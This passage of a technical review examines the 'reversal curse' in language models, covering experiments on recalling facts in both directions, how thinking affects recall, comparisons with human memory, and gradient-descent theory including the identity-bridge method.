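The models did much better when the researchers put the relevant training document in the context along with some unrelated ones. This too depended on the training data. Without training sequences that showed a fact and its reversal together, models given these documents reached only about 12% on the missing reversals. The researchers also supplied the right document themselves, so the experiments avoided the hard part of retrieval, which is finding it.

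### Recall and recognition

A model that cannot produce a name may still recognise it in a list. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. It scored each open answer by the share of the reference answer's words that the answer contained. All four multiple-choice options came from the same set as the correct answer, so a preference for names from the other set could not affect the result. The ranges below cover the six models, and guessing on the multiple-choice questions would give 25%.

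| Order in training | Question | Open | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Forward: name given, description wanted | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Reverse: description given, name wanted | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Forward: description given, name wanted | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Reverse: name given, description wanted | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

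On the name-first facts, the models did as well on reverse multiple-choice questions as on forward ones. The experimenters take this as a counterexample to the claim that models cannot understand that A and B are equivalent, and they think the curse is more likely a weakness in backward recall. But a model could answer the reverse questions using only the name-to-description link it learned in training, by recalling the description that goes with each of the four names shown and picking the name that fits.

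Models trained on description-first facts gave stranger results. They usually answered correctly when asked an open question about who composed "Abyssal Melodies". When the same question came with four names to choose from, they scored at about chance, although they had trained on facts in this direction. The experimenters explain that models start from the names when answering multiple-choice questions, and a model that has only learned to go from description to name can recall nothing useful from a name.

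To test this, they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. When a question gave a description from the description-first set, the fact the models wrote started with a name 71 to 89% of the time. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him, although its training text had named Uriah Hawthorne. Larger models, including a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, also failed on the description-first facts. So merely adding options to a question can stop a model from recalling a fact in the direction it was trained on.

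Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen found a similar pattern when no options were available. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to think, meaning to write intermediate text before answering. The model still could not go directly from a description to a name. Instead, it suggested names and checked each one by recalling its description, which Chaudhry and colleagues describe as using the forward link to make up for the missing reverse one. It scored well above chance this way, but still well below its score with the facts in the prompt, because it often made mistakes in checking.

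### Facts inside a wider body of knowledge

A single description of an invented celebrity is an unusually isolated piece of knowledge. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues also built a dataset of 110 connected categories of animals and objects. They based the categories on real ones but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". The training text was 2,200 short articles, loosely in the style of Wikipedia, describing the categories and their properties.

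After fine-tuning on these articles, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered reverse questions better than chance, but it scored much higher with the articles in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could answer some reverse questions without reversing anything. For example, if an article says that birds include eagles, the reversal is that eagles are a type of bird. A model that has also read that eagles have wings could guess this from the wings.

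The study of latent learning supports this explanation. Performance dropped when the experimenters chose wrong answers from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one, so having wings no longer distinguished them. In the thinking experiments, models also did much better on reversals when a chain of other facts led to the answer than when only the original statement did.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also used the nonsense categories but found reverse accuracy near zero. The results may differ because their test required the model to generate the right answer, whereas the Gemini test only required it to give that answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

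These indirect routes make a model more useful, and a Bayesian predictor would use them too. But it would also use the forward statement, which is much better evidence about the reverse statement than the fact that eagles have wings.

### From fine-tuning to pre-training

Pre-training on varied text may not have the same effect as fine-tuning on short, uniform sentences. Real documents often mention a person more than once. Berglund and colleagues point out that an article might say that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, and begin the next sentence with "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". A model trained on that second sentence has to predict the name after the description.

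Results on one of Allen-Zhu and Li's datasets suggest that repeating a person's name after the details does not help much. Every sentence in the dataset began with the person's full name, and the sentences were shuffled, so the name regularly followed details such as a birth date or a university. Reverse accuracy was still near zero, probably because the model could copy the name from the start of the biography and never had to retrieve it from its weights. That would also explain why moving some of the details ahead of the name's first appearance helped. If pre-training works the same way, how often a text gives a description before first naming the person matters more than how often it mentions the two together.

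Fine-tuning also adds facts after pre-training, which might be a special case. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by training models from scratch. They partly answered the objection that their models were small by repeating their tests with 5 million people, about fifty wordings for each sentence, and models 5.5 times as large. Reverse accuracy did not improve. They conclude that language models of any size "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", but their evidence for this general claim is limited to invented biographies with six details each. None of these experiments controls the order of facts in the pre-training of a large model, although the influence-function results of Grosse and colleagues also suggest that order matters.

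Fine-tuning on invented sentences also cannot show how many real facts appear in only one order in a large training set, because the experimenters choose the order within every sentence.

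## Real facts asked in both directions

Researchers have tested deployed models by asking them about the same real fact in both directions. These tests are closer to ordinary use because they need no invented people or fine-tuning, but the researchers can't control the order in which the training text states each fact.

### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues ran the earliest test of this kind in 2023, and it is now mostly of historical interest. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDB, the film and television database. GPT-4 named a parent for 79% of the queries, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they then gave it each parent's name and asked for the child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs. Even this score was generous, because they asked each question ten times and counted it as correct if any answer was right.

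Berglund and colleagues suspected that the training text usually named the celebrity before the parent. They called their conclusions tentative because they did not know what the text contained, and other explanations are possible. Most parents of celebrities are obscure, and the name "Tom Cruise" appeared far more often in GPT-4's training text than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". A parent's name may also belong to several other people. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, and that training may have generalized too broadly. The score also seemed to depend on the wording of the prompt.

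The team tested a pair in reverse only if GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its forward score on these pairs is 100% by construction. Comparing its 33% reverse score with that 100% would be unfair, but the selection can't explain the whole gap. If GPT-4 had been equally good in both directions, at 79%, it would have correctly answered at least 79% of the reverse questions about the selected pairs, unless knowing a celebrity's parent made it less likely to know the parent's child.

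The team addressed the privacy objection by testing Meta's Llama-1 base models, which were trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions or withhold information. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so a learned reluctance to discuss private people cannot be the whole explanation. The other objections still apply, because the parents were just as obscure and the pairs were still the ones GPT-4 could answer in the forward direction. If Llama-1 and GPT-4 were trained on much of the same web text, choosing pairs this way favours facts stated celebrity first in both models' training data.

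### When one name is rare

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) could examine the effect of obscurity directly because it used models with public training data. The research institute Ai2 trained its OLMo models on Dolma, an 11-terabyte collection of text that anyone can search. The researchers counted how often names from a large database of facts occur in Dolma. They then tested four relations that are their own inverses (being siblings, being married, being twin towns and sharing a border), so the forward and reverse versions of a fact differ only in the order of the names.

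The models had to label each statement true or false. For example, the researchers asked whether the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, and whether Raul has a sibling named Diego. One OLMo model labelled the first version true but not the second. Generally, when one name occurred at least 100,000 times in the training text and the other was much rarer, models labelled the fact true more often if the common name came first. When both names were common, the order made no statistically significant difference.

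So the obscurity of celebrities' parents probably accounts for part of the 2023 gap. This does not rule out an effect of word order in training, because obscurity and word order may go together. A writer who mentions Raul Maradona may well do so in a text about Diego, after Diego's name. Because He and colleagues counted names and not their order in sentences, their results cannot separate the two causes.

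Their scoring has another weakness. They counted a fact as recognised if the model answered yes to any of up to 36 versions with alternative names, and they scored only true statements. A model that was simply more likely to answer yes when a famous name came first would produce the same pattern.

### Two thousand facts from Wikipedia

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test. They built a benchmark, WikiProfile, from 2,150 Wikipedia facts and tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, the newest being Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. A model might get a fact wrong because it never stored the fact (the empty shelf in the title) or because it stored the fact but can't reach it (the lost key).

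Each fact links a source to a target, which appear in that order in the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page. For example, one page describes the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The forward question asks for the bassist, and the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with "three guys from Friends Again".

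The benchmark tests separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can use it. For each question $q$, Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers and had another model grade them. With $c_q$ correct answers and $i_q$ incorrect ones, the grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they showed it the Wikipedia paragraph up to just before the target. In one task the model had to continue the text, and in the other it had to answer a direct question about the target. They counted the fact as encoded if the model, without thinking, got a grade above 0.5 on at least one of these tasks. To test whether the model knew the fact, they asked it four questions without the paragraph. Two were forward and two were reverse, and the two questions in each direction were worded differently. They counted the fact as known only if the model's grade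 was above 0.5 on all four questions, and they measured this both with and without thinking.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1% | 45.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |

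Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models have stored nearly all of these facts and that most of their errors are failures of recall. But some of the difference between the columns comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task or question, it would count as encoding 99% of the facts and knowing only 66%. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but it still makes recall failures look more common than they are.

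Comparing forward and reverse questions doesn't have this problem, because a model has to pass two of each. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered the forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. All thirteen models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the reverse questions. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40 to 50% of the facts they didn't know.

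Restricting the comparison to encoded facts could favour the forward direction, because the storage tasks have the same answers as the forward questions. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all the facts, and reverse questions were still substantially harder. The pattern also held when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people or places with places.

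### Why the gap is smaller than in the laboratory

A gap of nine points is much smaller than the gap on invented facts, where models often scored above 90% forward and near zero in reverse. The most likely reason is that training text states many real facts in both orders. WikiProfile bases each fact's order on a single paragraph, but other pages may mention Bobby Paterson before his band. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical when the training data contained both orders.

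Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model that did no worse on WikiProfile's reverse questions about real facts than on the forward ones. But when Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned it on invented celebrities, it could not answer reverse questions about them. A general ability to reverse facts would have helped in both tests, so its success on real facts probably reflects what was in its training text. Fine-tuning may also store facts differently from pre-training.

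WikiProfile's reverse questions also sometimes contain extra clues. Several films might premiere at the same festival, so the benchmark asks which film "directed by Paola Cortellesi" premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. A model could identify the film from its director without using the festival. The reverse scores may therefore overstate how well models recall a source from its target alone.

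### Recall or storage

Calderon and colleagues also asked every question in a four-option multiple-choice format. Nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without a two-way association should do poorly on reverse questions in any format. Their conclusion, which can be called the recall reading, is that the reversal curse is "a recall phenomenon rather than a lack of bidirectional association".

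The alternative, the storage reading, is that training links the source to the target but not the target to the source. Under the recall reading, training links them in both directions, but the model sometimes fails to use the connection. The claim that models store direction-dependent associations therefore holds only if the storage reading is right.

The multiple-choice results fit the storage reading just as well, for the same reason as with the invented celebrities in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. The question about Bobby Paterson offers Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue as options, so a model with only forward links can pick the band that links to Paterson. A forward question already includes the band's name. Both kinds of multiple-choice question contain the name the link starts from, so a one-way link is enough to answer either.

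The findings of He and colleagues are hard to explain under either reading. If models stored every fact as a two-way association, they should recognise the Maradona brothers in either order. But a yes-or-no question contains both names, so a model with a one-way link could also have used it in either order. Models evidently don't always use a link just because its starting point is in the prompt.

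The tests for encoding can't settle the matter, because they all run in the forward direction. The model sees the paragraph, which normally includes the source, and has to supply the target. Calderon and colleagues reasonably left out a reverse version because the paragraph often contains the answer, frequently as the page title. As a result, a fact counts as encoded if the model can produce the target from the source. When a model fails only the reverse questions, they count the fact as a lost key, meaning it is encoded but the model can't recall it. The reverse link could equally be an empty shelf, meaning it was never encoded. Failures on only the reverse questions account for nearly half the facts the larger models don't know.

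### What thinking adds

Thinking raised GPT-5's forward recall by 12 points, to about 95%, and its reverse recall by 19 points, to about 93%, reducing the gap between directions from nine points to two. It also narrowed the gap in most of the other models, but not in the Gemma 3 models, which were not specially trained to think and were only prompted to reason step by step.

Calderon and colleagues consider three ways thinking might help. A model might produce more varied answers, and so reach the right one more often. It might work out the answer from other facts. Or the extra computation might help it find a fact it has stored. They reject the first explanation for models specially trained to think, because thinking made these models more consistent. They prefer the third because, with thinking, these models answered correctly for 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall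 directly, and for at most 20% of those they had not encoded. Each question also concerns a single fact, so answering it shouldn't require a chain of deductions.

But thinking could also help a model that has only the forward link. The model could propose candidates and check each one, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the invented celebrities, which in effect turns the question into a multiple-choice one. This strategy would also work mainly on encoded facts, because the model needs the forward link to check its candidates. The dependence on encoding therefore doesn't favour the recall reading.

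*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why thinking helps with recall, using models that can answer with thinking switched on or off. Most of the questions were about single facts, such as who wrote a given book. With thinking on, the models were right more often at the first attempt and were also more likely to give at least one right answer in up to 100 attempts. The second result suggests that thinking lets the models give some right answers that they would otherwise almost never produce.

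For the detailed experiments, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash. First, they replaced its thinking with the words "Let me think." repeated until the text was as long as the original. Even this filler raised first-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase once helped less, so the length mattered. The model does more computation with every token it produces, and it apparently used some of this computation to find the answer. Beyond a certain length, more filler stopped helping, and filler never did as well as real thinking.

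The rest of the benefit came from what the model wrote. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and showed it the remaining facts with thinking switched off. This list recovered most of the gain. In one example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it could after seeing its own list of the first nine. Recalling related facts seems to make the missing one easier to find, but it can also mislead the model. On one set of questions, 71.1% of answers were correct when all the facts in the thinking were true, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question.

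These experiments show that thinking does more than propose and check candidate answers, because filler text helped even though it contains no candidates. The model did often list possible answers, however, and when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the right one, the gain shrank but did not disappear. Gekhman and colleagues did not compare directions, so neither result shows how models answer reverse questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also the only model in WikiProfile that had no gap between directions.

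Better thinking might narrow the remaining gap. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that four reasoning models did not by default think in the way that best retrieves facts, and that reinforcement learning could improve this. Useful thinking can be any text that helps the model recall the answer, even if it isn't a logical argument.

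### Evidence that could decide

The clearest evidence comes from facts that researchers know the model learned in only one order. If the failure is one of recall, such a fact should leave some trace in the reverse direction, even one too weak to produce the right name. Berglund and colleagues found no such trace in their likelihood test.

The thinking experiments of Chaudhry and colleagues also suggest that the reverse link is missing from the weights. After reinforcement learning, their model could combine two facts from its fine-tuning data almost as well as a model with all the data in its prompt. For example, having learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, it could conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. So it could retrieve facts from its weights and use them. But it remained far behind the model with the data in its prompt on strict reversals, where no other chain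 of facts leads to the answer. If the weights had contained a reverse link, thinking should have retrieved it about as easily as the other facts. Instead, the model relied on proposing names and checking them.

Chaudhry and colleagues showed that thinking can produce correct reverse answers without a reverse link, so GPT-5's improvement on WikiProfile isn't evidence that it has one. Their result doesn't show that GPT-5 also proposes and checks answers on real facts, because they taught their model to do this with example reasoning written by another model.

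Coda-Forno and colleagues found a further sign of separate storage in small models they had successfully trained to answer in both directions. Inside these models, a fact was no more closely connected to its reverse than to various other facts. The models had apparently learned a separate entry for each direction instead of one for both.

The storage reading is therefore better supported for facts known to have appeared in only one direction in training. Real facts are harder to judge, and the answer may differ from fact to fact. A model probably has a reverse link, which it may sometimes fail to use, if the training text often gave the target first, but it may have no reverse link if the text never did. WikiProfile results don't show which of these cases applies to a given fact.

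Sorting reverse questions by how easily a model could list the possible answers could help separate these two explanations. One WikiProfile question asks which district in Pakistan's Lahore Division has an area of 3,995 square kilometres. The division has only a few districts, so a model could go through them and recall the area of each. Other questions have thousands of possible answers. If thinking works by proposing answers and checking them, it should help much more when there are few candidates. If it works by retrieving a stored reverse link, the number of candidates should matter less.

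Whichever reading is right, the models do not meet the Bayesian standard when they answer directly. When it thinks before answering, a model such as GPT-5 gets much closer to consistent answers on this kind of fact. But that result applies to the whole process of writing and checking text, which can give consistent answers even if the associations it draws on work in only one direction.

### Comparison with human memory

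People have some similar difficulties. When asked which letter comes before Q, they often start a few letters earlier and recite forward until they reach it. They learned the alphabet in one direction and use the forward order to answer a backward question, much as a thinking model does when it proposes names and checks them.

The similarity is weaker for pairs, which are more like the facts in these tests than lists are. In a typical experiment, people study pairs of unrelated words, then see one word from a pair and try to recall the other. They usually do about equally well whichever word they see. Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz proposed in 1962 that such associations are symmetric, and later work by Michael Kahana found that people who recall a pair in one direction can usually recall it in the other. A model that has learned an invented fact does not show this symmetry.

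People and models also learn under different conditions. Someone studying a pair of words can see both at once and rehearse them in either order, so they may be training themselves in both directions. A model gets no such practice in ordinary training. People might show more asymmetry if they had to learn the way models do.

Calderon and colleagues compare their results to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person is sure they know a word but can't produce it. People often recover the word when they make an effort or think of related things, and thinking seems to help models in a similar way. In the classic 1966 experiment, Roger Brown and David McNeill read out dictionary definitions of rare words and asked people for the words. This resembles a reverse question, since a dictionary goes from the word to the definition.

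But people in a tip-of-the-tongue state often have part of the answer. Many of Brown and McNeill's participants could guess the first letter of the missing word or its number of syllables. Models trained on invented facts in one order show no such partial recall in the other. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could not even produce a first name. The comparison may hold better for real facts, because a model's training data may have included the fact in both orders, leaving a weak reverse link that can be strengthened.

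Calderon and colleagues also mention the feeling of knowing, in which people who can't recall an answer predict, often correctly, that they would recognise it. Their multiple-choice results show that models can recognise answers they fail to produce, but the researchers did not test whether models could predict that they would recognise them. They present both comparisons as parallels in behaviour and do not claim that language models remember as people do.

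## Why gradient descent can store a fact in one direction

Language models learn by gradient descent. For each batch of training text, the procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Even a model small enough to train by hand fails on reverse questions.

### A model with four tokens

Suppose a language has only four tokens, A1, A2, B1 and B2. The model is a table of scores, with a row for each token it can read and a column for each token it can predict next. If $s(x, y)$ is the score in row $x$ and column $y$, the model's probability that $y$ follows $x$ is

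$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(x,y')}}.$$

Every score starts at zero, so every probability starts at 0.25. The training data consists of two pairs, A1 followed by B1 and A2 followed by B2.

The loss on the first pair is $-\log p(B_1 \mid A_1)$. In row A1, a gradient step of size 1 adds $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ to the score for B1 and subtracts 0.25 from each of the others. The second pair has the same effect on row A2. After one step on each pair, the scores are:

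| Token read | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| A2 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward prediction has improved to

$$p(B_1 \mid A_1) = \frac{e^{0.75}}{e^{0.75} + 3e^{-0.25}} \approx 0.48.$$

After ten steps the probability is about 0.92, and it approaches 1 with more training. Rows B1 and B2 still contain only zeros, because the loss on the training pairs does not depend on them. Given B1, the model assigns A1 a probability of 0.25, the same as A2, however long training continues. In Berglund and colleagues' likelihood test, the right name was likewise no more probable than a random one.

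Training on other facts in both orders doesn't help either. Adding the pair B2, A2 would change row B2 but not row B1, and adding thousands of pairs of other tokens would still leave row B1 unchanged. The small models that Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues trained on thousands of reversals failed in this way.

This outcome depends on how the table stores its scores, not only on the loss function. If the table kept one score for each pair of tokens and used it in both directions, the same training would raise $p(A_1 \mid B_1)$ to about 0.43. But that table would also reverse relations that hold in only one direction, such as "mothered".

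### From the table to a transformer

In a real model, tokens don't have separate rows of weights, so training on one token can affect predictions after another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) that the reversal curse can still occur with some of this overlap between tokens. Their simpler model represents each token by an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, and scores token $y$ after token $x$ as $x^\top \Theta y$, where $\Theta$ is a matrix of trained weights. If the embeddings are "one-hot", each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, $\Theta$ is exactly the table above. The theorem instead uses fixed random embeddings, which are almost at right angles to one another when $d$ is large, so training on one token has little effect on the others.

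The training data contains many pairs in both orders and one pair in the forward order only. Let $L_t$ be the training loss at time $t$ and $L^{\text{rev}}_t$ the loss on the missing reversal. With high probability, at every point in training,

$$\frac{L^{\text{rev}}_t}{L^{\text{rev}}_0} \ge \left(\frac{L_t}{L_0}\right)^{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes if the embeddings are large enough. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, cutting the training loss to a thousandth of its initial value lowers the reverse loss by at most 7%. The result also covers fine-tuning, since the initial weights can come from earlier training as long as the model's guesses about the new pairs start out close to uniform.

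For thirty facts and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, "large enough" in the proof means embeddings with more than $10^{22}$ dimensions, whereas real models use thousands. Zhu and colleagues report that a size on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary was sufficient in their experiments, so the proof probably requires more dimensions than necessary. But for models of realistic size, the support comes from those experiments, not from the theorem.

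Zhu and colleagues also analysed a one-layer transformer, which uses attention to form a weighted mix of information from the tokens it has read, then converts that mix into scores for the next token. Each training sentence has three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. They prove that the probability of each trained answer approaches 1, while the right answer to a reverse question left out of training never becomes more probable than a uniform guess. They attribute this to an asymmetry in the weights, since training can strengthen the link from A to B without strengthening the link from B to A.

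The proof assumes that the last token the model reads does not attend to itself, which weakens this result considerably because that token is the relation in these sentences. The model therefore predicts from the entity alone, which makes it equivalent to the table. No training data could teach it that two relations are inverses. Zhu and colleagues also consider two-token relations, but in that analysis attention eventually settles entirely on the entity, so the relation still has no effect.

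The same mathematics applies to chains of facts. Suppose a model learns that A leads to B and that B leads to C, and then has to output directly where A leads in two steps. Training has raised the score for B in row A and the score for C in row B, but it has lowered the score for C in row A, where C is a wrong answer. The model can still get from A to C by writing B first and then C, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is why writing out intermediate steps helps. This account fits the thinking model that Chaudhry and colleagues trained, which could combine two facts from its fine-tuning data.

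Ignoring the relation is an even bigger problem for this second theorem, because the training data also includes complete examples, in which A leads directly to B and indirectly to C. A model that predicts from A alone can't give both answers a probability above one half, so it can't fully learn even the training examples.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments on deeper networks are more informative, because those networks can use the relation. They trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the 60 missing reversals. Changing the number of layers, the vocabulary size or the length of the names made no difference. Models also failed on chains of facts, except when the three entities in each chain shared a token, which a model could have copied without combining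 any facts.

### Why some unseen inferences succeed

Because each token has its own row, the table implies that a model can never draw a conclusion it wasn't trained on, but real models do draw some. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on text that stated the home cities of invented people and, for a fifth of them, the language they spoke. For the rest, the models ranked the right language first or very near first among ten candidates. A good theory of the reversal curse should explain why this inference succeeds when reversal fails.

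A large model can usually fit its training data in many ways. Weights that fit equally well have the same loss, but gradient descent still tends towards some of them, a tendency known as its implicit bias. With the loss used for language models, the weights can keep growing and the loss can keep falling without ever reaching zero, so only the proportions between the weights settle. These tend towards the proportions of the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, where the margin is the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's score.

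Which weights count as smallest depends on how the model stores them. The relevant matrix, $W$, converts what attention has selected into scores. Zhu and colleagues had treated it as a single matrix, as theorists often do. Real transformers store it as a product of two matrices, $W = W_O W_V^\top$. Both versions can represent the same functions, but gradient descent treats them differently:

- With a single matrix, it favours a small Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry adds to this norm separately, so an entry that no training example needs stays at zero.
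- With a product, it favours a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This norm is small when the rows and columns repeat a few simple patterns.

For example, suppose two people live in Paris, and the training text contains the fact that one of them speaks French but nothing about the other's language.

| Score for | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
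| French | 1 | $g$ |

The Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{3 + g^2}$, which is smallest when $g = 0$. The nuclear norm of a two-by-two matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries plus twice the absolute value of its determinant. For $g$ up to 1, this gives

$$\sqrt{3 + g^2 + 2(1 - g)} = \sqrt{4 + (1 - g)^2},$$

which is smallest when $g = 1$. The nuclear norm thus favours completing the pattern, and the model infers that the second person also speaks French.

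Huang and colleagues proved a general version of this result and tested it by training one-layer models of both kinds on the same data. The data covered twenty cities with four residents each, but gave the language of only one resident per city. Both models fitted the training data perfectly, but only the model with two matrices correctly predicted the other residents' languages.

Completing a pattern differs from reasoning, because the calculation comes out the same even if "French" is replaced by something unrelated to Paris. Huang and colleagues also gave the five large models arbitrary associations, for example between sports and types of music. The models extended most of these to new people, though less reliably. One model did no better than chance when the data paired cities with the wrong languages, such as Paris with Japanese, perhaps because these pairings conflicted with what it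 had already learned.

### A pattern with too little to complete

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, applied this theory to reversal. (The three theoretical papers come from an overlapping group at Berkeley.) Suppose the training text says that Alice's husband is Bob, and the reverse question asks for Bob's wife. The model has one layer and always gives the name and the relation equal attention. The relation contributes the same scores for every couple, so it can favour wives over husbands as answers, but it can't favour Alice over any other wife. That has to come from the name. For each couple, the part of $W$ that matters has four entries:

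| Score for | After reading Alice | After reading Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | $f$ | $g$ |
| Bob | $l$ | $m$ |

The forward sentence requires $l$ to be at least 1 and doesn't constrain the other three entries. With $l = 1$ and $f = m = 0$, the nuclear norm is $1 + |g|$, which is smallest when $g = 0$. Ma and colleagues prove that after forward-only training, the correct wife's margin over any other wife is exactly zero. In the Paris example, three known entries determined the fourth, but here only one is known, so there is no pattern to complete.

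To fix this, Ma and colleagues add sentences that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which they call the identity bridge. These sentences require $f$ and $m$ to be at least 1 as well, so three of the four entries are now known. By the same calculation as before, the norm is smallest when $g = 1$. Reading either name then raises the scores of both, and the relation determines which one the model answers with, so in effect the weights store the couple once and the model can use it in either direction.

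This calculation leaves out the scores' average across couples. Ma and colleagues include it and prove that the right wife still scores higher than every other name, including Bob's. Both identity sentences are needed. If training includes the one about Alice but not the one about Bob, the norm is again smallest at $g = 0$.

Combining the two ways of storing $W$ with the two kinds of training data gives the following margins for the right wife over other wives:

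| Training data | Single matrix | Product of two matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Forward sentences only | Zero | Zero |
| Forward and identity sentences | Zero | Positive |

The bottom left entry follows from the same argument as the four-token table. With a single matrix, training changes the scores for the token after Bob only when Bob is the input token, and all the wives are equally wrong answers in the sentence "The name of Bob is Bob".

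The theory's results depend heavily on its assumptions. Ma and colleagues give every name a one-hot embedding, make the embedding of "wife" the exact negative of the one for "husband", and set the identity relation to zero. The model therefore starts with the information that the two relations are opposites. They defend this as an idealisation of a known regularity in word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". The theorems also describe the weights with the smallest norm, but the underlying lemma doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach them. In a simulation with ten pairs, the trained weights did match the predicted ones.

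### A test on a pre-trained model

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 100 invented couples, made by pairing real first names at random. A second task used parents and children. When trained only on forward sentences, the model learned them but answered almost none of the reverse questions correctly. With the identity bridge, it answered about 50% correctly on both tasks.

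The wording of the added sentences turned out to be crucial. When the model trained on plain sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", it never learned to reverse. The successful version used three questions for each couple:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Bob", repeated six times.
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Alice".
- "The name of Bob is?" with the answer "Bob".

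The test question was "The wife of Bob is?" Ma and colleagues designed this version so that reversal would have the same form as the Paris example. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both have the name Bob, and in the training text the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, so completing the pattern makes Alice the wife of Bob.

The main competing solution was to copy the name in the question. Copying gives the right answer when the model is asked for the wife of Alice's husband, but it also leads the model to say that Bob's wife is Bob. Within a few training steps, the model made this error almost every time. The error then mostly disappeared, but slowly returned later in training. With the plain wording, the model made it about 60% of the time by the end. Ma and colleagues think copying is hard to eliminate and keeps accuracy well below 100%.

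Accuracy also depended heavily on the length of the names. It was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, such as "34", but only about 10% for three-token names, such as "Catalina". The theory represents each name by a single token, and Ma and colleagues leave the gap between that case and longer names as an open problem. Full names like "Daphne Barrington" usually take several tokens, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for most facts about people.

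Their tests of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, give the theory some support. In models that store $W$ as a product, weight decay is known to favour a small nuclear norm, so more of it should help reversal. Increasing weight decay from 0.15 to 0.20 raised reverse accuracy from 12% to 50%. Accuracy peaked at 55% with weight decay of 0.30 and fell to 33% at 0.45. A small nuclear norm may not be the only reason for the initial rise.

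The 50% figure is close to the best the method achieved, because Ma and colleagues searched for the most favourable learning rate and weight decay. They also kept the sentences about each couple in the same training batch, which would rarely happen in ordinary pre-training.

### Whether the added sentences give away the answer

Ma and colleagues say their method breaks the reversal curse without training on reversed data. A sceptic could reply that "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is in effect a reversed sentence, because it uses the word "wife" and makes the model produce "Alice" as the answer.

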